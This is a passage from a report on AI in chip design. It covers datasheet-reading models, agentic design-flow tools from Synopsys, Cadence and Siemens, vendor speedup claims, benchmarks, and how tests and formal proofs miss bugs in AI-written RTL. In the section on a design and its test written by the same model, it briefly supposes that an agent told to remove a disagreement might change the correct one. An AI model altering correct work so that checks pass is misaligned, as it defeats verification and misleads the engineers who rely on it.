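Misreading a datasheet can do more damage. Suppose C moves 8 bytes on each clock tick, and its datasheet lists a typical clock speed of 1 GHz and a worst-case speed of 625 MHz. The correct figure for the table is 625 million × 8 bytes, or 5 gigabytes a second. A program that uses the typical speed instead calculates 8 gigabytes a second and keeps C as a candidate. C then scores highest with either set of weights, at 9.0 with the first and 8.25 with the second. Static timing analysis would later show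 that C can't run at 1 GHz in the worst conditions, but by then engineers would have designed the rest of the chip around it.

### Optimising configurable hardware

Many blocks have adjustable settings, such as the size of a memory or the width of a bus. Ten settings with four options each allow more than a million versions, so engineers can search them with the same methods they use to tune design tools. Recent research applies these methods to chiplets, which are small chips combined in one package.

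*CHICO-Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose changes, then formulas to estimate power, performance, area and cost. It reports a lower overall cost than simulated annealing on matrix multiplication, though each step took longer. The agent did less well when all the goals had equal weight, which the paper attributes to having no main goal to reason from. On two smaller tasks, both methods chose almost the same hardware, and most of the agent's advantage came from how it arranged the calculations.

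*LLM-Augmented Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Policies for Chiplet Design Space Exploration* (2026) criticises earlier systems for relying on a language model to predict the performance of any design. Its own method uses the model only to suggest search directions, alongside a numerical search by Bayesian optimisation. *Beacon* (2026) uses several agents to choose hardware parameters for chips that run neural networks.

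These three systems adjust the parameters of simulated or modelled hardware. They don't compare products from different suppliers, so their results give little evidence of how well a program would judge a licence or a verification record. *DS2SC-Agent* (2026) is closer to real products, since it turns a chiplet's specification into a simulation model. An engineer could use such models to try out several chiplets before buying one, but the system doesn't choose among them.

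### Language models that read datasheets

Yang and colleagues tested how accurately a language model reads datasheets by asking it 100 questions about ten circuit-board components, including sensors, a clock and a memory chip. The model scored 87 when given the datasheets as plain text and 97 with DS2Agent, which first organises each datasheet into checked facts and formulas. Scores on timing questions improved most, from 16 to 20 out of 20. Scores on questions about reliability and environmental conditions, the kind that would have mattered for block C, rose from 7 to 9 out of 10.

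Even 97 per cent accuracy may be too low for an unsupervised choice. The table of memory controllers contains 18 entries. If a program gets each one right with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others, it fills in the whole table correctly about 58 per cent of the time (0.97^18). At 0.87, this falls to 8 per cent. Many of these errors wouldn't change the choice of controller, but the engineer can't tell which ones would without checking them.

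Yang and colleagues had already chosen the ten components, so they didn't test selection. Their largest gain was in the average time to produce a working driver program, which DS2Agent cut from 737 seconds to 25, but the 25 seconds exclude the time it had already spent writing the core of each driver.

pcbGPT does select components. Given a description of a circuit in ordinary language, it works out which functions the circuit needs, searches the library of the board-design program KiCad for suitable parts, reads their datasheets and connects them. If it can't read a datasheet, it reports the part as unavailable, so that the agent can try another. King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026), in *pcbGPT*, tested it on 20 tasks by comparing its circuits with reference designs, including any parts the task required. The best model produced a correct circuit at the first attempt 90 per cent of the time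 overall, and 72 per cent of the time on the hardest tasks.

This is the most direct measurement of automatic selection among these studies, but the score combines choosing the parts with wiring them, and a circuit can pass without containing the best part available. The library search returns names, pins and package shapes, so it doesn't account for price or stock. King and colleagues conclude that the system can't yet replace expert review.

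*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) set a harder test. It gave models a circuit description and a set of datasheets, checked each design against electrical rules and then simulated it. The best model passed 8.15 per cent of the time. The gap between 90 and 8 per cent doesn't measure the value of pcbGPT's tools, because the tasks and checks were different. King and colleagues avoided simulation because many common parts have no simulation model.

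Other systems handle one part of the job. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) picks candidate chips from a catalogue before loading their pin lists and wiring rules, which keeps the amount of text small. *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework* (2025) describes an agent that looks for reusable hardware before designing anything new, and takes feedback from people. *DRCY* (2026) instead starts with a finished circuit diagram. It takes the part numbers, finds the datasheets and reviews the design against them, so it could catch a misread voltage limit after someone else had chosen the part.

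### Agents that connect blocks

ASIC-Agent searches a database of open-source IP blocks, indexed by function and specification, and can connect a circuit to Caravel, a ready-made chip design with space for the user's own circuit. Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025), in *ASIC-Agent*, tried it with three language models. These are the scores for the tasks closest to IP selection and connection:

| Task | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
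|---|---|---|---|
| Manage blocks with the IP package manager | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Connect a serial port | 100 | 28 | 90 |
| Connect general-purpose pins | 75 | 85 | 75 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models in the test, also awarded the points by checking the agent's files against a list of requirements, while a script confirmed that the testbenches ran. People reviewed and refined this grading. A score of 100 means that the agent met the listed requirements, but it does not prove that the connection works. Allam and colleagues report no task in which the agent had to choose between rival blocks and justify its choice.

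*SLDB* (2025) also tests connection but not selection. It gives models a set of accelerators, circuits that speed up particular calculations, to fit into a larger chip. *LACE* (2026) uses agents to add new instructions to existing processor cores. It reports that the code of one open-source core is more than 243,000 tokens long, too much for a model that can read 128,000 at a time. When a block is too long to read at once, an agent has to work from excerpts or from a summary like an IP-XACT file, and may miss a restriction that appears only in the code.

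Surveys of the field suggest that few researchers have worked on selecting IP blocks. Liu and colleagues sorted the main outputs of 115 agent systems into hardware code, verification material, netlists, layouts and a small remainder. None of their summaries of agent products announced by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens mentions choosing IP blocks. No system in Zang and colleagues' main table chooses among ready-made blocks. Companies may have private tools that do this, but there is very little public evidence that a program can choose a block from competing suppliers as well as an engineer can.

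### Changing the choice, tracing the block and judging the advice

A bad choice of IP block becomes more expensive to correct as the design progresses. If engineers replace a processor core in the first week, they may only have to edit a diagram. After six months, they may also need a new bus, address map and floorplan, new tests and changes to the software. After tape-out, they need a respin. A team can limit this risk by having a second person check the facts behind each hard constraint and by simulating the leading candidates before signing a licence.

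The company also has to track which version of each block it used, so that if a supplier announces a bug in version 2.1 of a memory controller, engineers can find every design that contains it. IP-XACT labels each description with its vendor, library, name and version, but someone could edit the files and leave the label unchanged. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, exposes such a change. Yang and colleagues store hashes of the driver and related software with their hardware measurements, so that later users can tell which version each measurement applies to. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that a test result is evidence only for the version tested.

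Licences need similar records because a licence might cover only one product, or require the company to publish its changes to an open-source block. If an agent copies part of that block into a new file, the obligation may remain even though the supplier's name is gone. A record of where each file came from also helps engineers investigate a suspected malicious circuit.

The company that recommends a block may also profit from it. Synopsys, for example, sells design tools and licenses IP blocks, and it bought Virage Logic, a supplier of memories and interfaces. A recommendation tool from such a company could favour the company's own blocks, but none of the studies above tested whether any tool does. Engineers can protect themselves by asking for the full list of candidates, the reason for each rejection and the weights behind the score. In the memory-controller example, a supplier of B could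 have made its block win by raising the weight on verification from 0.2 to 0.5, without misstating any fact in the table.

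## Agents that run the design flow, 2025 and 2026

An agent that runs the design flow does the work that engineers normally do between tool runs. Given a goal, such as laying out a netlist for a 5-nanosecond clock, it divides the job into steps and writes the commands for the first tool. It then reads the tool's report and decides whether to change something and try again, go on to the next step, or stop. A tuner such as DSO.ai also runs tools repeatedly, but it chooses among settings that people listed in advance, while an agent can write a new command in response to an unexpected error message.

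### One timing violation in two rounds

Take the three-gate path used earlier to explain timing analysis, with its detour in the wiring and its required time of 220 picoseconds. The delays of the register, inverter, detour, AND gate and OR gate add up to

80 + 20 + 15 + 50 + 60 = 225, so slack = −5

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix this in at most five rounds without changing the clock period.

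In round one, the agent runs timing analysis, finds the failing path in the report and picks its slowest gate. The library has a faster OR gate that takes 50 picoseconds, so the agent writes a command to swap it in and runs the analysis again. The larger gate puts more load on the AND gate, which slows from 50 to 57:

80 + 20 + 15 + 57 + 50 = 222, so slack = −2

In round two, the agent sees that the AND gate is now the slowest and swaps that as well. Its delay falls from 57 to 51, while the extra load slows the inverter from 20 to 22:

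80 + 22 + 15 + 51 + 50 = 218, so slack = +2

The larger cells may have pushed others aside and caused a timing problem on another path, so the agent has to rerun timing analysis on the whole design, including the check for data that arrives too early, and then check the design rules. If it uses up its five rounds, it should return the problem to the engineer with a record of what it tried. As of September 2026, no vendor had described when its agents give up or call for help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

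In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar sequence on a real design. Their system, PDAgent, laid out TinyRISCV, a processor core of about 15,000 cells, in a 28-nanometre process. The worst slack was −14 picoseconds after placement and −127 after the tool built the clock network. Optimisation raised it to +1, and it was +21 after routing. Routing left one design-rule violation, which a last round of optimisation removed.

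PDAgent divides the loop among five agents. A planner sets the order of the steps, a worker runs the layout tool, and an analyser extracts the important numbers from long logs. A debugger looks for the causes of errors, and an optimiser compares several possible changes before choosing one.

### Open research systems

ChatEDA, an early research system, takes a design from RTL to a finished layout by dividing a request into steps and writing the scripts that run each tool. ORFS-agent, whose developers include Kahng, has the narrower task of tuning the OpenROAD flow's parameters. Its language model reads the results of each run and chooses the parameters for the next. OpenROAD Agent writes scripts for the same tools and corrects them using the error messages.

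Li and colleagues argue that earlier tests covered only parts of this work. ChatEDA's benchmark, for example, has 50 tasks and mainly tests whether a model can write the right script. A correct placement script can still produce a layout that the router can't finish, so a score on separate scripts doesn't show whether an agent can complete a chip.

Liu and colleagues counted 43 new agent systems in the first eight months of 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. They left out systems that only answer questions or write something in a single attempt. The count measures how much researchers are publishing and is weak evidence of how well the agents work. Liu and colleagues also point out that an agent's own report of success isn't enough, because the next tool has to accept everything the agent passes on. For example, a good netlist delivered with an outdated constraints file can still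 cause timing failures.

### Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

The three companies that dominate EDA all announced agents of this kind in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) finds that in each of them, a language model proposes a step, one of the company's established engines checks it, and the agent decides what to do next. The vendors call these engines deterministic, but Chan and colleagues found that some commercial layout tools are not.

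Synopsys calls its agents AgentEngineer and the platform beneath them Autopilot. The platform has three layers. Long-running agents at the top pursue a goal such as full test coverage and assign limited jobs to task agents, which call the ordinary tools. If a simulation finds a bug, a task agent groups the errors in the logs, proposes a cause and checks it against the recorded signals. The system then rewrites part of the RTL to show that the fix works, and lists the changes. Synopsys (2026) says the top-level verification agent works out its goals from the specification, the design, existing tests and the user's instructions. A separate agent for physical design covers floorplanning through signoff.

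Cadence bought the startup ChipStack in November 2025 and released an agent under that name in February 2026. It writes and debugs RTL, plans tests and writes testbenches. It translates an engineer's request into commands for the timing and verification engines rather than replacing them (Tom's Hardware, *Cadence embeds AI 'super agent' to assist engineers when designing EDA tools*). Cadence has since added InnoStack for synthesis and layout, ViraStack for analog and custom circuits, AuraStack for circuit boards and complete electronic systems, and AgentStack to coordinate them.

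The Questa One Agentic Toolkit from Siemens contains five agents, which write RTL, check its style, look for errors where signals pass between different clocks, plan tests and debug failures. Another Siemens product, Fuse, coordinates agents across at least nine of the company's tools, from RTL to manufacturing checks.

| System | Engines that check its work | Availability by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
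| Synopsys AgentEngineer | Simulation, emulation and debugging tools; Fusion Compiler for layout | More than 50 customer projects in September; general release planned for the end of 2026 |
| Cadence ChipStack | Xcelium for simulation, Jasper for formal verification | Early access since February; "Level 5" version due for early-access customers in the second half of 2026 |
| Cadence InnoStack | Cadence's layout and signoff tools | Socionext, a chip designer, was installing it for production work in October |
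| Siemens Questa One Agentic Toolkit | Questa verification tools | Introduced in February; MediaTek reports gains from it |
| Siemens Fuse | Solido, Aprisa, Calibre and Tessent, among others | Launched in March; accounts of the newer "self-verifying" version differ |

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes the newer Fuse agents as "running in production", but Tom's Hardware wrote two months later that Siemens had promised them for upcoming releases. Synopsys (2026) showed its verification agent with a new language model at an Nvidia conference in early December but didn't announce a general release. Most of these products were therefore still in trials or early use when their makers published the speed claims below.

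Running the agents has also become expensive. Paul Cunningham, a senior vice president at Cadence, said agent costs had "really started to explode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* (2026). Cadence and Synopsys have responded by training open models on chip-design tasks, using results from their own engines. Cadence reports that its trained model does up to five times as much work per token as the model it started from. Synopsys reports that its own does 11 times as much as an unnamed leading model on verification tasks. Cadence also claims up to 30 per cent better quality but does not say what it measured.

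### Autonomy levels

Cadence and Synopsys each wrote their own scale for rating their agents, from Level 1 to Level 5, similar to the scales for self-driving cars. Both companies claimed Level 5 in 2026.

Cadence's scale has five levels: optimisation software, chat, complex reasoning, agent workflows and full autonomy. Cadence defines full autonomy as taking a design from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". Rob Knoth of Cadence qualified the Level 5 claim, telling Tom's Hardware that the June demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4.

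Synopsys's scale starts with one agent doing one step and rises to groups of agents that make their own decisions. The company described a workflow from specification to RTL as Level 4 in March and its new agents as Level 5 in September. Anand Thiruvengadam, who manages the product, said Level 5 meant carrying out a complex workflow autonomously within limits set by people, who still approve the crucial steps.

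Zang and colleagues use a third scale, which ends at Level 4. At Level 3, the agents do the tasks while people monitor them, and at Level 4 the whole flow from RTL to layout runs without human intervention. Synopsys's Level 5 agents would probably be at Level 3 on this scale because people still approve the crucial steps. Siemens doesn't assign levels to its agents.

A useful common measure would include the size of the design, the steps the agent completed, and how many times or for how many hours an engineer had to step in. None of the three scales requires this information.

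### Claims of 50-fold and 10 per cent

Tom's Hardware collected most of the figures below. Tenstorrent's comes from a release by Cadence.

| Claimed gain | Task | Baseline | Measured by | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10× | RTL design and verification tasks | Not stated | Cadence | February |
| Up to 4× | Formal verification of three blocks | Not stated | Tenstorrent | February |
| 2×, up to 5× in some cases | Specification to verified RTL | A team working for four to six months | Synopsys | March |
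| Over 40× | One round of RTL validation at Nvidia | Five weeks | Not stated | June |
| Up to 50×, with 20% more coverage | Reaching validated RTL | Synopsys's own flow without agents | Synopsys | July |
| 25–40% | Debugging time | Not stated | Synopsys, with AMD evaluating | July |
| Over 10× | Measuring a cell library | A flow that took weeks | Siemens | July |
| 10–30% | Writing RTL | Engineers' current methods | Fujitsu | September |

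All the figures come from vendors or their customers, and customers who agree to appear in a press release are unlikely to be those with the worst results. Figures given as "up to" some amount describe the best case, not the average.

The 40-fold claim was partly a forecast. Design & Reuse's *Cadence Unveils Industry’s First Fully Autonomous Virtual Engineer for Chip Design* says each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents to run hundreds of simulations. The arithmetic is consistent, since five weeks divided by 40 is 21 hours. But some of the time saved may come from running more simulations at once, which would also have helped without an agent.

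The gains Synopsys claims for its agents depend heavily on the baseline. In March it claimed a gain of 2 to 5 times for going from a specification to verified RTL, and in July it claimed up to 50 times for reaching validated RTL, which sounds like almost the same result. The March figure compares the agents with a whole team's months of work, while the July figure compares them with a particular verification flow.

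Fujitsu's 10 to 30 per cent doesn't contradict either figure, because it measures only the writing of RTL. It may also be closer to what an ordinary engineering team would notice. Verification takes more than 60 per cent of the design cycle, according to Zang and colleagues. If it takes exactly 60 per cent, and agents make all of it 50 times faster, the whole cycle takes

0.4 + 0.6/50 = 0.412

of its former length. The project is then 2.4 times faster, and this assumes that agents speed up every part of verification equally, including the parts where engineers argue about what the specification means.

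Claims about circuit quality have the same problem. Cadence (2026) says its new RTL agent reduces area by an average of 24 per cent and power by 18 per cent, but it compares the agent's code with a general language model's. An expert's design could be smaller than both. Honda was still evaluating the agent when Cadence announced it.

### Why layout speeds up less

The largest claims for agents concern RTL and verification, where they work on code. A simulation usually gives a clear pass or fail, and a company can run hundreds at once. The slow part is often triage, in which an engineer reads the failures and decides which to investigate. Language models can do much of that reading.

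Suppose a simulation takes 10 minutes and an engineer needs four hours to diagnose a failure. If an agent diagnoses it in 5 minutes, a round of simulation and diagnosis falls from 250 minutes to 15, almost 17 times faster. In physical design, the same four-hour diagnosis might follow a 48-hour tool run. The agent saves the engineer the same amount of time, but the round only falls from 52 hours to about 48, which is 8 per cent faster.

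Knoth told Tom's Hardware that some layout tools run for days or weeks. Training a model on this work is also slow because reinforcement learning needs many attempts, whereas AI companies are used to getting results in minutes. A change that improves timing may increase power, so the agent often has no single pass-or-fail test to aim for. Tuners such as DSO.ai had also already made some of the easier gains.

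The Siemens cell-library example is an exception, but it fits this explanation. Before engineers can use a library, they have to simulate every cell across many temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations to get delay figures like those for the selector cell in the first section. These simulations are separate from one another, and a program can check their results. In Siemens's demonstration, the engineer asks the agent to measure the libraries and fix any problems, and adds "I am going to bed". Siemens says setup fell from hours to minutes and the whole job from weeks to days.

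Some customers report or expect large gains in physical design. According to Cadence, Socionext expects InnoStack to raise overall productivity by up to 5 times, but Socionext made this estimate while still installing the system. AheadComputing, a processor company, says Synopsys's agent reduced manual work between RTL and signoff but gives no figure.

### An independent test of physical design

PDAGENT-BENCH contains 353 tasks, including 90 questions of general knowledge, 210 scripts to write and 10 complete layouts. Li and colleagues tested 11 models. They work mostly at universities, though one of them is at Nvidia, and the benchmark also tests their own agent. These are the first-attempt scores of the two strongest models:

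| Task | Number | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 80 | 82 |
| Reading tool reports | 11 | 75 | 64 |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 21 | 73 | 76 |
| Timing analysis | 11 | 73 | 73 |
| Scripts for equivalence checking | 22 | 82 | 73 |
| Scripts for late fixes after routing | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Scripts for Synopsys's layout tool | 88 | 45 | 34 |
| Scripts for Cadence's layout tool | 90 | 42 | 37 |

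The models did much better on the subject itself than on the tools' commands. GPT-5.5 failed 52 of the 90 tasks for Cadence's tool. In 48 of those failures, the command was roughly right, but a detail was wrong, missing or badly formatted. For example, it wrote `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. These scores date from spring 2026, so newer models may do better. Some categories are also very small, and in a category of ten tasks, one task changes the score by 10 points.

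Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 11 models under test, also graded the written answers. Three engineers graded the same answers and usually gave scores a few points lower, though some differences were larger. On general knowledge, for example, Claude gave GPT-5-mini 80 per cent and the engineers gave it 70.

Error messages from the tools, such as the rejection of an option that doesn't exist, weren't enough to get an agent through a complete layout. An agent without extra help failed in the first stages, and one that could search the tools' manuals rarely got past the second. PDAgent did much better because it had "skill packs", which contain working scripts, advice on settings and debugging instructions, all based on senior engineers' knowledge.

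PDAgent used GPT-5-mini for these layouts. On its own, that model had correctly written only 6 per cent of the scripts for Synopsys's tool and 13 per cent for Cadence's. With the skill packs, it took all ten designs through routing, using an average of 53 exchanges with the tools. Much of its ability to complete layouts therefore came from the engineers' stored procedures. A company without such procedures, or moving to a new process, might not get the same results.

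Six of the ten layouts finished with no timing failures and no design-rule violations. The other four were:

| Design | Cells | Worst slack (ps) | Design-rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port controller | 368 | −90 | 0 |
| Small Nvidia accelerator | 270,072 | +2 | 19 |
| Open910 processor | 754,981 | +8 | 125 |
| Large Nvidia accelerator | 1,478,865 | +21 | 85 |

The three largest designs all broke manufacturing rules. Li and colleagues blame the designs' complexity and PDAgent's limited tools for late repairs. The small controller shows that size isn't the only difficulty. Even the six clean layouts weren't ready for manufacture, because the test didn't compare the layouts with their netlists.

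The agent also placed macros, the task at the centre of the AlphaChip dispute. A vision model with eight billion parameters used images of the layout to revise five candidate placements, for up to five rounds each. On the Ariane processor, its timing misses totalled 4 nanoseconds, compared with 245 for the best competing program. However, its result used more area, and a fair comparison would give the competing programs the same number of attempts.

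### Processors

Two of the ten designs in PDAGENT-BENCH, TinyRISCV and Open910, are processors. People had already written the RTL for both, and the agent only turned the netlists into layouts. A report that AI "designed a processor" could describe only this layout work, or the much larger achievement of also choosing the processor's structure, writing the RTL and verifying it.

Zang and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human involvement. AlphaChip's layouts had reached production by then, but it only places macros.

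### Designing the chips that run AI

Several companies that make AI chips now use AI to help design them. Google has used both AlphaChip's layouts and AlphaEvolve's circuit changes in its TPUs. Cadence named Nvidia as the user in its 40-fold claim, and Nvidia's engineers already use billions of hours of computing a year for simulation. AMD has been evaluating Synopsys's debugging agent.

When Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of standard cells. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said that this used to take eight engineers ten months and that AI had reduced it to one night. The task suits automation because each cell already has a known function, so a program can check the new version against it. Dally added that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a new GPU from start to finish.

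Tenstorrent used Cadence's ChipStack agent to verify three blocks of its next designs, and ran the agent on its own AI processors. The three-month trial cut verification time by up to a factor of four, but Tenstorrent didn't say how much sooner the finished chip would be ready.

Nvidia's and Tenstorrent's figures both measure single tasks. To find out whether AI chips are arriving sooner, a company would have to compare the time from specification to tape-out for similar chips designed with and without agents. It would also have to count respins, since correcting a faulty chip and manufacturing it again can use up the time saved in design.

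## Errors in AI-produced designs and what the checks catch

Each program that checks a chip can detect only certain kinds of error. An AI-produced design can fail in at least six ways:

| Failure | Example | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid code | A missing declaration | Compiler |
| Wrong function | A signal that arrives one cycle early | Simulation, or a proof against a reference design or an assertion |
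| Missed timing or layout rule | A path that is 5 picoseconds too slow | Static timing analysis, design rule checking |
| Poor PPA | A correct multiplier that is larger than necessary | Synthesis and layout reports, compared with another design |
| Insecure design | A debug port that opens for a second, hidden password | Proof of a security property, or expert review |
| Misread specification | A selector with its two inputs swapped | Comparison with the specification by someone who reads it correctly |

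Compilers, timing analysis and layout checks apply fixed rules, so they work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the design. *CktFormalizer* (2026), for example, takes generated circuits through synthesis, place and route, both main layout checks and a simulation of the final gates.

A circuit can pass all of these checks and still have poor PPA. *FormalRTL* (2026) describes agents that write RTL for tasks of more than 1,000 lines and use equivalence checking to confirm its function. The generated circuits were typically larger and slower than hand-optimised versions.

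### Passing the tests and failing the proof

Youngman and colleagues write that 44.2 per cent of generated designs that passed a testbench failed formal equivalence checking. They also cite a 3,500-line limit for generated designs. Both figures come from *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and apply more narrowly than they appear to.

The 44.2 per cent figure is for one model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the 50 small designs in the second version of RTLLM, which average 46 lines. Jin and colleagues ran the original testbenches, then used equivalence checking on the designs that passed. GPT-4 Turbo passed the tests 51.3 per cent of the time. If 44.2 per cent of those passes failed equivalence checking, only about 29 per cent of all its answers were equivalent to the reference circuits. Some of the designs that were not equivalent may still have been acceptable, because a design can differ from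 the reference where the specification leaves the behaviour open.

The 3,500-line figure is the average size of four complete systems, and all ten model configurations scored zero on them. The module sizes that Jin and colleagues list add up to about 470 lines for the smallest system, an encryption circuit, and over 10,000 for the largest, a processor. The models therefore failed even at under 500 lines, and the study doesn't identify a length at which failure begins. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and FormalRTL's 1,000-line tasks and the seven designs by Yin and colleagues, which averaged 780 lines, suggest that newer systems can handle longer code.

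Jin and colleagues also wrote stricter tests for 60 single modules. These tests run every line of the reference code, but some faulty designs still passed:

| Model | Passed the tests (%) | Equivalent to the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| o1-preview (one answer per module) | 13.3 | 13.3 |

A test can run a line without exposing a mistake in it. The selector's only working line is `y = s ? b : a`, and a single test runs it. If that test sets both a and b to 1, the version with swapped inputs, `y = s ? a : b`, passes too.

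Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, found a much larger gap. They took small chips from Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures designs by students, hobbyists and others, removed one module at a time and asked models to rewrite it from the surrounding code. Valid Verilog from three representative models passed the chips' own tests 95 to 97 per cent of the time. Yet the best of 11 models, whose code was valid 87 per cent of the time, produced a module equivalent to the original in only 23 per cent of its attempts.

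Much of this gap comes from weak tests. The median project's tests covered about 67 per cent of the design and contained one assertion. The models also had no specification and had to guess the missing module's function. The proof tool could confirm that the reference was equivalent to itself in only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks. Ghorab and colleagues dropped the rest, but some generated modules may still have failed because the tool couldn't complete the proof.

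Professional tests miss bugs too. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip with a mature set of tests. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert 564 bugs into four of its blocks, and 241 passed every test. The researchers set aside duplicates, changes that didn't affect the circuit's behaviour, and bugs that only affected situations the tests never reached. The remaining 68 changed the circuit's outputs during the tests without causing a failure, and the researchers confirmed that at least 41 of them violated the specification.

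One of the four blocks generates pulses of a set length and period. Its test program compares a pulse with the expected one only if the period is correct, and skips the others without reporting an error. A bug that changes the period therefore prevents the comparison that should have caught it.

This experiment measures how well the tests catch bugs. It doesn't show how often AI-written designs contain such bugs, because people wrote the original circuits. OpenTitan also normally runs its tests with more random starting points, which might catch some of the 68. Formal proofs were already catching bugs that tests missed before engineers used language models. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) reports many instances at Intel in which a revised design passed its tests but equivalence checking found a fault in a rare case.

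### When the designer and the checker share a mistake

These studies compared AI-written code with a design someone had already written. A new project has no such reference, so a team might ask one model to write the design, the testbench and the assertions.

Müller, Liu and Drechsler (2026) describe a system of this kind in *LLM-Enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs*. One agent turns the requirements into scenarios in structured English, such as "Given the reset signal is low, when the clock rises, then the result should be A + B". A second agent uses these scenarios to write the RTL, and a third uses them to write the assertions. A formal tool then tries to prove that the RTL satisfies the assertions. All the agents use the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.

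Suppose a selector's output y is required to equal a when s is 0, but the first agent reverses this and writes "when s is 1, y should equal a". The second agent writes `y = s ? a : b`, and the third writes an assertion that y equals a when s is 1. The formal tool correctly proves the assertion, even though the selector doesn't meet the requirements. Müller and colleagues chose structured English partly because it is easy to read. An engineer could spot the mistake by comparing the scenario with the requirements before any code exists.

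To illustrate the effect of a shared mistake, suppose a model misreads 10 per cent of specifications, so that 100 designs in 1,000 are wrong.

- If an independent test misses the mistake 20 per cent of the time, the escape rate is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent, or 20 designs.
- If the test shares the misreading 80 per cent of the time and catches it otherwise, the escape rate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent, or 80 designs.

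A second, independent test that also misses 20 per cent would reduce the 20 escapes to 4, but one based on the same misread scenario could miss all 80, however many inputs it uses.

Failures are also harder to interpret when the same model writes both a design and the reference for testing it. If the two disagree, either could be wrong, as *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) points out. An agent told to remove the disagreement might change the correct one.

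One precaution is to write the tests without looking at the design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that generates its tests from the specification alone, so that mistakes in the RTL can't influence them. An ambiguous sentence in the specification can still mislead the model in the same way when it generates the design and when it generates the tests.

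Another precaution is to use models from different companies. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, asked four models for five designs each on tasks from CVDP, the harder benchmark from NVIDIA. A formal tool grouped the designs that it could prove equivalent. For each task, the researchers took the largest group and counted how many of the four models had contributed to it:

| Models in the largest group | Tasks | Correct |
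|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 (95%) |
| At least three | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| At least two | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Any number | 70 | 44 (63%) |

Agreement among all four models was good evidence that a design was correct, but it occurred on only 19 tasks (27 per cent), too few to estimate its reliability precisely. On one of those tasks, all four models produced provably identical designs that failed the official tests. The researchers used the same tests to judge correctness, so any shared mistake that the tests miss would count as a success.

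The formal proof was important to this result. Alvanaki and colleagues also tried grouping the same designs by simulating them with AI-written tests instead. When all four models agreed, they were right 84 per cent of the time with tests from Gemini or GPT, but only 43 per cent with tests from Claude. On one task, Claude's tests put four faulty designs in the same group as sixteen correct ones because the test inputs never revealed the difference. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may write better tests.

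A model can also review code by reading it. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29 per cent of the faulty designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only 3 per cent, but it also accepted only 14 per cent of the correct ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on pairs of correct and faulty designs and found that the models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code. A low miss rate is useful only alongside the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also miss no bugs. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict removed much of the false rejection.

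Researchers have also trained models to predict whether two circuits are equivalent. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes these predictions as useful mainly for sorting candidates before a formal check, because a statistical prediction can't guarantee that two circuits match for every input.

### Assertions written by language models

Engineers can prove an assertion without a reference design, which makes assertions attractive for new RTL. But a proof is useful only if the assertion expresses what the specification means. An assertion that is too strict fails on correct designs, and one that is too weak holds for faulty ones. An assertion can also be vacuous, meaning its condition never occurs. For example, an assertion that begins "if s is 2" holds for every selector, because the one-bit signal s is never 2.

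*Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) counts a repair as successful only if the formal tool proves every assertion and shows that the conditions being checked can occur. The system had five attempts at each circuit. It succeeded every time on an arithmetic unit, but never on a counter or an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requests to serve. The conditions being checked on the counter could not occur, and the paper attributes the arbiter failures to an ambiguous specification.

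Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for inserted bugs that OpenTitan's tests had missed. Without seeing the RTL, the model read the specification and a record of the signals from a passing test, then listed anything that seemed to contradict the specification. It correctly described the bug in 55 of the 68 cases. In a separate step, the model turned these reports into assertions, which a formal tool checked on both the faulty design and the original. An assertion counted only if it failed on the faulty design, held on the original and was not vacuous.

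Of 167 assertions, 71 met this standard and 86 failed on the original design. The 71 good assertions exposed 41 of the 68 bugs. A simpler version of the method, which generated assertions without access to the signals, exposed only 11.

Many of the 86 rejected assertions expressed the documentation correctly, but OpenTitan's RTL didn't follow it. For example, according to the documentation, disabling a channel of the pattern generator returns its outputs to their inactive levels. In the RTL, a channel disabled partway through a pattern stays active. This contradiction accounts for all 31 rejected assertions for that block. A formal tool can't determine whether the documentation or the RTL is wrong, so a person has to decide.

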